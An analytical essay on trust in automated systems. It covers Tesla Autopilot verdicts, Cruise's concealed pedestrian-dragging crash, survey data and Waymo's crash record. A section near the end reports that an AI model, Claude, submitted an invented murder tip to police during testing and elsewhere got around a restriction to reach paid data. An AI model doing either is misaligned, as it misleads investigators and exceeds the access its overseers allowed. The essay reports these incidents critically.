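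One failure should have little effect on trust in other machines, even identical ones, if they have a long record. Suppose the firefighter's model of robot has completed 990 of 1,000 searches, and she treats the whole record as evidence about her own robot. One more failure lowers the success rate from 99 per cent to about 98.9. A person who knows only that a robot somewhere has failed may lower her expectation by several percentage points, as in the first example. News reports usually cover the crash and not the thousands of uneventful trips before it. To judge how much one crash should matter, a reader needs the number of trips as well as the number of failures.

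## How accidents and their disclosure damage a company's reputation

News reports of a crash usually cover how the company behaved as well as what the machine did, and a company can lose its reputation over either. The problem often starts long before the crash, when the company overstates what its machine can do. People then rely on the machine too much, someone gets hurt, and the public learns that the machine can't do what the company promised.

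Each step makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Customers may ignore the advertising, or they may rely on the machine too much simply because it has worked well for weeks, as the owners in the cat-feeding experiment did. The accident may have another cause. If the public blames the person in the driver's seat, the company's reputation may survive.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, concluded that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to think the system can do more than it can. Other carmakers used more modest words, such as "assist". In 2025 a California judge found that Tesla's use of the name in marketing was deceptive. Tesla then dropped the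 name from its marketing in the state and avoided a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars there.

It is easier to show that a name could mislead people than that it did. Tesla has used this difference to defend itself against car buyers suing over its "self-driving" promises. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, the company argues that the buyers cannot sue as a group because there is no proof that they all saw the alleged misstatement on its website.

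There is better evidence that drivers relied on Autopilot too much. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In more than half of the crashes where investigators could tell, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the crash. NHTSA also thought Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much Autopilot let them do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add warnings and checks through a software update. Some updated cars also crashed, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

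These findings don't show how many of the crashes the name "Autopilot" caused. A system called "Lane Assist" that let drivers look away for just as long might have led to nearly as many crashes. Autopilot also isn't always at fault when a Tesla crashes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a car that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

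All four steps came up in a trial over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee's Tesla ran a stop sign at a T-junction while he was reaching for a phone he had dropped. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The victims' lawyers said that Tesla had misrepresented Autopilot and led McGee to think it would prevent such mistakes. Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025) reports that McGee testified that Autopilot had "failed him". Tesla replied that he was solely to blame because he also had his foot on the accelerator.

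In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The driver got the other two thirds or so of the blame, which fits the experiments by Awad and colleagues, where people blamed the human more than the machine when both had made mistakes. Most of the $243 million reflected what the jurors thought of the company, because $200 million of it was punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant's conduct. The other $43 million was Tesla's share of the compensation.

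Disclosure was an issue in this trial too. The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the car, and Tesla said it had honestly believed the data were not there. The recovered data showed that Autopilot had plotted a path straight through the couple. Tesla called this evidence prejudicial.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (S&P Global's *US federal judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla*), and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* quotes their brief). Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a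 case page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

How much the verdict hurt Tesla's reputation is unclear. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* called the effect unclear at the time and noted that the technology had improved vastly since 2019. Sales figures don't help much, because the verdict's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Tesla delivered fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, but deliveries had already fallen in 2024, and buyers had other reasons to stay away, including Elon Musk's politics and the growing number of rival electric cars.

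### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In July 2023 it bought full-page newspaper advertisements calling humans "terrible drivers". The city's emergency crews had complained dozens of times that robotaxis blocked roads and got in their way. On 17 August, a week after a state commission allowed Cruise to charge the general public for rides, one of its cars failed to give way to a fire engine with its lights and siren on, and the collision injured a passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, told Cruise to halve its fleet.

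In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, reconstructed what happened next from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. The Cruise car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was in its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour and its driver fled.

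The impact sent her into the path of the Cruise car. If the car had braked the instant she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it reached her, it would have stopped just in time. But it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again with her underneath. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. The car dragged her 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, until a slipping wheel triggered a fault response. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time. She survived with severe injuries.

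Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because critics had attacked the company for blocking traffic. If so, Cruise made this accident worse by trying to repair earlier damage to its reputation. The published reports, which are partly redacted, don't confirm this explanation.

Contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see it was already pulling over. Cruise's staff in San Francisco nevertheless logged a minor collision at first, and concentrated on persuading the media that the Nissan's driver was to blame. At 3:45 am the crisis team received a message saying that the car had moved with the woman under it. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew this by the time the company briefed outsiders later that day.

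| Who | What Cruise showed or sent them | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 3 October | A video that stopped at the impact | Nothing |
| City officials, 3 October | The full video | They noticed it and asked questions |
| California DMV, 3 October | The full video, according to Cruise, over a poor internet connection | Nothing from Cruise, according to the DMV, which heard of it later from another agency |
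| NHTSA, 3 October | The full video, but not during their meeting | Cruise did not discuss it |
| NHTSA, 1-day and 10-day written reports | An account of the crash without the dragging | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 30-day written report, 2 November | An account of the crash with the dragging | Cruise described it |

Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) explains that Cruise planned to let the video of the accident "speak for itself". Cruise's staff considered the dragging of the pedestrian their biggest issue, and felt they had "dodged a bullet" when the regulators didn't ask about it. City officials did ask, but they had no power over robotaxis.

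The DMV got the full video at meetings that began on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 cars. The chief executive resigned, ten employees involved in briefing regulators left, and the company cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel published its investigation in January 2024 and found no conclusive evidence that Cruise employees knew about the dragging on the night of the crash. The firm blamed Cruise's handling of regulators on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" mentality, and called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. But Cruise paid for the investigation, and the lawyers did not interview any regulators. The evidence on whether the DMV saw the dragging on 3 October therefore comes mostly from the memories of people on Cruise's side.

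Over the following year, California's utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information, and Cruise then agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. On 10 December, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis.

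Cruise fits the four steps less neatly than Tesla does. It promoted its cars as better than human drivers, although according to the technical report it commissioned, an attentive human would not have driven on after such an impact. But nobody was riding in the car, and the woman in the road had not chosen to depend on it. If anyone relied on the car too much, it was Cruise, which had removed the safety drivers and let its software control whether the car moved after a collision. Koopman thinks that Cruise removed the drivers too early and that one of them could have prevented the dragging.

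### Whether silence hurt Cruise more than the crash

Koopman judges that a lack of openness "arguably hurt Cruise far more" than running the woman over and dragging her. The fire-engine collision is the best evidence for this. The same regulator let Cruise keep half its fleet after that crash in August, even though the Cruise car had broken the rules of the road and a passenger was injured. After the October accident, it let Cruise carry on for three weeks and took the permits away only after discovering what Cruise had left out.

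The California DMV learned at nearly the same time that a Cruise car had dragged a person trapped under it and that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Either could have led the DMV to suspend Cruise's permits, and the DMV gave both reasons in its suspension order: the cars were not safe for public use, and the company had misrepresented safety information. A regulator can react this strongly to a crash alone, since Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the fatal crash in Tempe without accusing Uber of hiding anything.

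Koopman's main source is also biased towards this conclusion. The lawyers focused on who told what to whom, and safety engineering was outside the scope of both reports. A company that wants its permits back has an interest in blaming bad communication by managers who have already left, which is easier to fix than a car that loses track of pedestrians. Koopman himself recommends assuming that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, and he spends much of both of his papers on the technical failures.

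Cruise's direct costs, however, were higher for the accident than for the poor disclosure. It reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, while the three penalties for poor disclosure add up to about $2.1 million. If Koopman is right, the silence hurt Cruise more through the loss of permits, managers and time than through the penalties, but nobody can say how much of that loss Cruise would have avoided by describing the dragging on 3 October.

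GM's withdrawal is even harder to blame on the silence. Koopman wrote about the suspension of operations and the upheaval that followed, before GM withdrew. GM put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, eight months after the accident, and by December Cruise had cars back on the road with safety drivers. When GM pulled out, it cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. It had already spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and expected to save over $1 billion a year by restructuring it. Companies don't always give their real reasons, but losses on that scale are enough to explain the closure without the scandal.

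The accident probably still mattered, because Cruise lost over a year when it could have carried passengers, while Waymo kept expanding, and that delay made the remaining cost harder to justify. So Koopman's judgement is plausible for the 2023 suspension, since the regulator may well have imposed a ban rather than a restriction because it felt misled. Cost better explains the end of the company, and Cruise's silence was at most one of the things that raised that cost.

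### A false tip to the police

A company can also be slow to report an accident because it doesn't know one has happened. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in the form as though it might know something about the case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators.

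According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It had taken 72 days to notice the tip and took another nine to tell the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Cruise knew about the dragging within about six hours but took a month to include it in a report to NHTSA. A rule requiring companies to report faster would have shortened Cruise's delay a lot but Anthropic's very little, which called for better monitoring.

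Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described this kind of incident and several others, including cases where Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police made their own part public the same day.

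Anthropic judged the incident by its outcome, and was right that a tip in a spam folder did little harm. The police were concerned that a machine had presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew about a killing, and the next such tip might get through the filter. A company that describes an incident only by its outcome can seem to overlook why people are concerned, even if everything it says is accurate.

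Anthropic had not told the public that Claude could safely be left to fill in police forms, so this case lacks the first step, overstating the machine's ability. Like Cruise, Anthropic itself relied too much on the machine, letting it act on real websites without checks that would have caught the tip. Anthropic has since turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. The episode irritated one police department, but no one has measured its wider effect on Anthropic's reputation.

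### The limits of case studies

A regulator suspended a company that had kept quiet about an accident, and jurors punished a carmaker in a trial about misleading claims. These cases show that such consequences are possible, but not how often they happen, because people write case studies about companies that got into trouble. Any firms that exaggerated just as much but never had a serious crash have not been studied for it. Nobody measured opinion of Cruise just before and just after the public learned of its silence, so the evidence of damage to its reputation is mostly how a few regulators and GM acted.

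Koopman goes further than the evidence allows when he writes that the cover-up "is always worse". Suppose that admitting an accident costs a company an amount D, that getting caught hiding it costs a further K, and that outsiders have a chance q of finding out. Hiding the accident then costs q(D + K) on average, which is more than admitting it only if

q > D/(D + K).

If being caught hiding an accident adds three times the damage of the accident itself (K = 3D), hiding it is the worse choice whenever the chance of discovery (q) is above 25 per cent. Cruise's case suggests that K can be large. It provides almost no evidence about q in general, because accidents that stay hidden never become cases to study.

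The probability that Cruise would be found out must have been close to 1. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, well past the crosswalk, city officials had watched the video, and over 100 employees knew. Keeping quiet was wrong, and it was also likely to hurt the company. In Philadelphia, the police did not know that an AI model had written the tip until Anthropic told them, and they might never have found out. Anthropic was publicly criticized after this disclosure. The criticism was fair, but if companies get bad publicity for small incidents only when they disclose them, some will choose not to.

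### What companies have to report

Reporting rules make silence less attractive by adding a legal penalty to K. They also raise q, since regulators can compare a company's report with those of the police, hospitals and other drivers. The main US federal rule for cars is a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. It covers crashes in which a driverless system, or a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot, was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. The earlier version, which applied to Cruise, required a first report within a day and an update after ten days.

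Cruise filed both of those reports but omitted the dragging from each, so a deadline alone would not have helped. The longer deadline may even produce better first reports, because a company has time to collect the facts, but a fleet with a dangerous fault could stay on the road for most of a week before the federal regulator hears about it. What happened to Cruise afterwards probably deters companies more than either deadline does, since NHTSA and the prosecutors both treated an incomplete report as an offence in itself.

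Rules for AI software are newer and cover much less. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip in a spam folder would almost certainly fall outside it. The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so the law would not have shortened the ten weeks in which nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip.

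## What limits public confidence in driverless vehicles

Few people have ridden in a driverless car, so most judge these cars by their reputation, which is poor. Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in one, even though cars run by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, crash much less often per mile than human drivers. Some of that discomfort is undertrust, but people also have reasons for it that a low crash rate doesn't address.

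### Fear of riding since 2017

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who were afraid fell during 2017, then rose again the next spring after several accidents, including the Uber crash in Tempe.

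| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) covers the rise in fear that year, which fits the idea that news of accidents frightens people. The share who were afraid grew most among millennials, from 49 to 64 per cent, according to Automotive Fleet. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) found that the fear was slow to fade.

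The larger rise in 2023, of 13 points, is harder to explain this way because AAA published the figure in March, seven months before the Cruise accident. Automotive Fleet quotes AAA's director of automotive research as not having expected the rise. Fear can evidently jump without a notorious robotaxi crash. Such a crash doesn't always raise it either, since fear was slightly lower in the next survey, which Carey describes in *AAA*.

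In a 2025 survey, 61 per cent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, 26 per cent were unsure about them and 13 per cent would trust one, InsideEVs reports. The survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book, so the drop in the share who were afraid, from 66 to 61 per cent, could be due to chance.

A separate survey series gives less reason to think people are warming to the technology. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on about 2,000 respondents a year. Over that period, drivers became less trusting of self-driving cars to prevent crashes, whether the cars drive themselves under some conditions (Level 4) or everywhere (Level 5). Their trust in Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge, increased.

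### Surveys in 2026

Surveys in 2026 differed in how they worded questions about driverless vehicles. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a national Pew Research Center survey, and *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a larger one. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* covers Los Angeles County, where residents can hail Waymo cars. GB News' *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* describes a poll by the price-comparison site Go.Compare, and Ipsos (2026) surveyed people in 31 countries.

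| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| Batur and Pendyala | 8,567 US adults, February–March | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
| USC Schaeffer | 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, 20 February–10 May | Safety from accidents or injuries in one | 9% safe or very safe |
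| GB News | 2,000 UK adults, January | Using a driverless taxi | 46% would not feel safe |
| Ipsos | People in 31 countries | Riding in a self-driving car | 36% would feel safe, 36% unsafe |

Opinion in the 31-country survey was evenly split overall, but people in Asia-Pacific and Latin America were more likely to say they would feel safe. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries and found that 57 per cent of adults were uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in answers to the report's three questions about AI, so nationality explains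 little about any one person's views.

People can be uneasy about today's self-driving cars but optimistic about later ones. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most people in London feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars, but tend to believe that they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. Broderick (2026) reported on 1 October, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that people in the United States may be warming to the technology, though many are not ready to hand over the driving completely.

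YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026, while more of them would consider using it. The impression score is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 30% of people like Waymo, 10% dislike it and 8% would consider a ride. After the service opens in more cities and appears in the news more often, 35% like it, 25% dislike it and 15% would consider a ride. The impression score has fallen from +20 to +10, while the share who would consider a ride has nearly doubled. These changes could come from different people, with some who had no opinion coming to dislike Waymo while others became willing to ride.

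Someone may resent what robotaxis do to taxi drivers' jobs and still take one home because it is the nearest car. People's willingness to consider riding in a robotaxi is therefore a better guide to what they will do than their impression of robotaxis, which better indicates how they might vote on a ban.

### Waymo's crash record

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, but not how far their cars have driven. Waymo publishes its mileage, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

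Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver. They were in 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

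The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they kept only 22 per cent of the 736 they examined from all companies. They could have misjudged some, but even a large error would not change the overall result. If Waymo's 64 crashes were 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Even if the researchers should have counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the rate would still have been 36 per cent lower.

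Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas to the end of June 2026. They show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, regardless of fault, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. Waymo has an interest in reporting good results, but its figure for injuries is close to the one IIHS calculated for earlier years. The research behind Waymo's figures has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re (Quartz, 2026).

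There is less evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo reports 47 fewer serious-injury crashes up to March 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94 per cent. That implies about three crashes instead of 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo has covered, too few for a reliable comparison.

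Critics also object to the benchmarks used to judge Waymo's safety. Quartz notes that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also uses human crash rates for surface streets, which are a poor guide to safety on freeways. Fitzgerald (2026) argues that human drivers are too low a standard, because they die at ten times the rate of public-transport passengers, and that robotaxis add traffic. This is a good objection if a city is choosing between robotaxis and buses, but it matters less to someone who would otherwise drive.

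### Recalls and traffic violations

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that causes no collision, and most of Waymo's recent trouble has been of this sort. In Atlanta and Austin, its cars passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December, reporting no collisions. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it (summarised in The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The update may still have reduced how often this happened, since nearly a year had passed, but the later incidents suggest that it didn't solve the problem.

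Waymo's cars also had trouble on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall in 2026, after cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. In November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. It called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

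Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars entering closed freeway lanes and the other for how its cars behave where a person is directing traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that some cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo said that the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a fix.

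According to Rivers, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its entire fleet. That number is less alarming than it sounds, because every car runs the same software and the same update can reach them all. The two freeway recalls within a year are more worrying, because Waymo had already had a chance to deal with closed roads.

### Whether riding makes people trust the cars

The most popular explanation for low confidence is that few people have tried a driverless car. Pew found that 5 per cent of US adults had tried one, and Batur and Pendyala found 7 per cent. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of people who had ridden in one were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5 per cent of those who hadn't. Batur and Pendyala, who also counted people who were "somewhat comfortable", found 72 per cent among those who had ridden in one and 21 per cent among those who hadn't.

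Riding in driverless vehicles may have made people comfortable with them, or people who were already comfortable may have been more likely to ride. If riding changed nobody's mind, Batur and Pendyala's figures would require about 20 per cent of comfortable people to have taken a ride, roughly eight times the 2.6 per cent among everyone else. That difference is plausible, since few people pay for a ride they expect to dislike.

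At the other extreme, if riders started out no more comfortable than anyone else, riding would have won over nearly two-thirds of those who were uneasy beforehand. This is less plausible, because younger and more educated people were more likely to have ridden, and they are also more comfortable with the cars in general. Batur and Pendyala found that 18 per cent of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3 per cent of those with some college education. Among people aged 25 to 44, 13 per cent had ridden, compared with 1 per cent of those over 64.

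Riding in a driverless taxi probably builds some trust, but people who are already comfortable with the cars are probably also more likely to ride. In the experiments on robots, trust usually rose when people watched a machine succeed, and an uneventful taxi ride is a success. To measure the effect, researchers could offer free rides by lottery, then compare trust among everyone who received the offer with trust among everyone who didn't. They would have to include the people who turned the ride down, because excluding them would leave a group that was more comfortable with the cars from the start.

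Even if riding accounted for the whole difference, it would have had little effect on national opinion so far. About 25 per cent of all adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey were comfortable riding alone, only four percentage points more than among people who had never ridden. Riding also doesn't seem to remove every worry. Three in four people wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as everyone else.

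### What people see and read

People who haven't ridden in a driverless vehicle have to rely on what they see on the street and in the news. The AAA Foundation suggests that coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and driving through police scenes may have made people doubt the vehicles' safety. This is plausible, but the survey didn't measure what respondents had read or watched, and AAA's own figures only sometimes line up with accidents.

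Nor does seeing the cars go about their business seem to be enough. Los Angeles residents rated robotaxis the least safe form of transport for accidents and injuries. Only 9 per cent called them safe, compared with 27 per cent for private cars, 19 per cent for buses and 12 per cent for services with a driver, such as Uber. (The last gap was not statistically significant.)

That ranking conflicts with the crash record more directly than any national survey does, because Waymo is the only robotaxi service in the county. Its cars had 71 per cent fewer crashes per mile there than human drivers. USC Schaeffer says that residents may distrust other drivers' reactions to the cars rather than the cars themselves. But the IIHS rate counts every crash involving a Waymo, including those that other drivers caused. Many residents seem to think that Waymo's cars are less safe than private cars, when the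 crash record indicates the opposite.

### How safe people want the cars to be

Some people may accept that driverless cars are safer than the average driver and still think they aren't safe enough. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) trace this to two biases: algorithm aversion and people's belief that they drive better than average, which makes a car that is only safer than the average driver seem less safe than their own driving.

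Let r be a driver's own crash rate as a share of the average. A robotaxi is safer for her than driving herself only if it reduces the average crash rate by more than

1 − r.

The 68 per cent cut in crashes that IIHS found would make a robotaxi safer than a driver who crashes half as often as average, since that takes a cut of more than 50 per cent. But a driver who thinks she crashes a fifth as often as average would need a cut of more than 80 per cent to consider the robotaxi safer than herself.

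In a AAA survey, 73 per cent considered themselves better-than-average drivers (Korosec, 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars*). Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, calls such beliefs an illusion that is slowing the adoption of a life-saving technology. But some of these drivers must be right, because a few terrible drivers pull the average down. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the rest would crash at 56 per cent of the average rate. Waymo's overall crash rate would still be about 42 per cent lower than theirs, but its rate in San Francisco would be 17 per cent higher.

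In a US poll, YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 80 per cent of respondents said they would feel very or somewhat safe as a passenger in a car driven by a person, and 25 per cent said so of a driverless car. Pride in their own driving can't explain the difference, because a passenger's driving skill is irrelevant in both cars. Algorithm aversion fits better, and so does a mistaken belief about the facts, since 42 per cent (34 per cent in another wave of the poll) expected driverless cars to increase the number of people killed or injured if their use became widespread.

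It can also be reasonable to hold driverless cars to a higher safety standard than human drivers. A fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once, and a safety estimate based on a few crashes may be too optimistic. Someone who wants to be sure that driverless cars are any safer than human drivers should therefore look for a large estimated improvement. Pedestrians bear part of the risk without choosing it, so they may fairly expect more safety than a passenger who saves money by riding.

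### Control over the car

People mind depending completely on the machine much less in a driverless train than in a road vehicle they can't steer. The AAA Foundation found that between 2019 and 2025 drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways but less comfortable with automated robotaxis, buses and private cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board.

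So losing control can't be the whole explanation. A train on its own track has no cyclists to avoid, and Londoners have been getting used to driverless trains since 1987, when the Docklands Light Railway began running without drivers. The preference for staff still suggests that people want someone who can step in.

Wanting to be able to take over may lead people to trust the wrong kind of vehicle. The AAA Foundation's respondents worried least about Level 2 systems, in which the driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. In 2025, 47 per cent were very or extremely concerned about a Level 2 system malfunctioning, compared with 81 per cent for a Level 5 car. But the crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, show how poorly people can monitor the road and take over. It is unclear from the survey whether people who prefer Level 2 expect to stay alert or just like knowing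 that they could take over.

### Jobs, privacy and strangers

Some people probably have objections to driverless vehicles besides safety. In March 2026 the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a market research group, surveyed 2,081 US consumers, and 53 per cent said they would not ride in a robotaxi. Telling people to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe" changed opinion only a little, techyes reports, though some may not have believed the assumption even for the sake of argument.

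Britons fear job losses more than anything else from driverless cars, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026). In the Go.Compare poll, nearly a third of people said they would avoid driverless taxis because they oppose replacing human drivers with machines, compared with 38 per cent who worried about a malfunction. A lower crash rate does not address the objection about jobs, and strengthens that objection if it helps robotaxis to spread.

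Many Americans also worry about cost, hacking and privacy. The AAA Foundation found that 72 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about the price of fully self-driving (Level 5) vehicles, 68 per cent about hacking and 61 per cent about the privacy of their data. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 25 per cent of respondents would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless vehicle, and 16 per cent sharing one with strangers.

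For some passengers, having no driver is an advantage. In Los Angeles, 21 per cent of women rated robotaxis safe from harassment or crime, while 13 per cent said the same of services with a driver. Men saw little difference (25 and 23 per cent). A woman going home late might therefore choose a robotaxi even if she thinks it is somewhat more likely to crash.

### When low confidence is justified

Most surveys are about "driverless cars" in general, while most of the good evidence is about one company, Waymo. Outsiders can't calculate how often a company's cars crash if it doesn't publish its mileage, so people who distrust those cars aren't ignoring the evidence. The AAA Foundation's questions about Level 5 are even less related to Waymo's record, because they concern a car that can drive itself anywhere at any time, and no such car exists. Doubts about such a car are consistent with Waymo's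 good record in five urban areas.

Even with Waymo, the right amount of trust depends on the road. The company's record supports riding in its cars across Phoenix on ordinary streets, but a person could do that and still think California was right to keep the cars off its freeways. Parents in Austin have good reason to be wary of the cars around school buses until NHTSA determines whether the update works. The cars' failures to stop for school buses don't prove that they are more dangerous than human drivers overall, though, since people pass stopped school buses too.

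Companies can't expect the public to make these distinctions without the figures. IIHS president David Harkey says the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. If every company had to report its driverless miles alongside its crashes, people could at least find out whether a given company's cars have a record like Waymo's.
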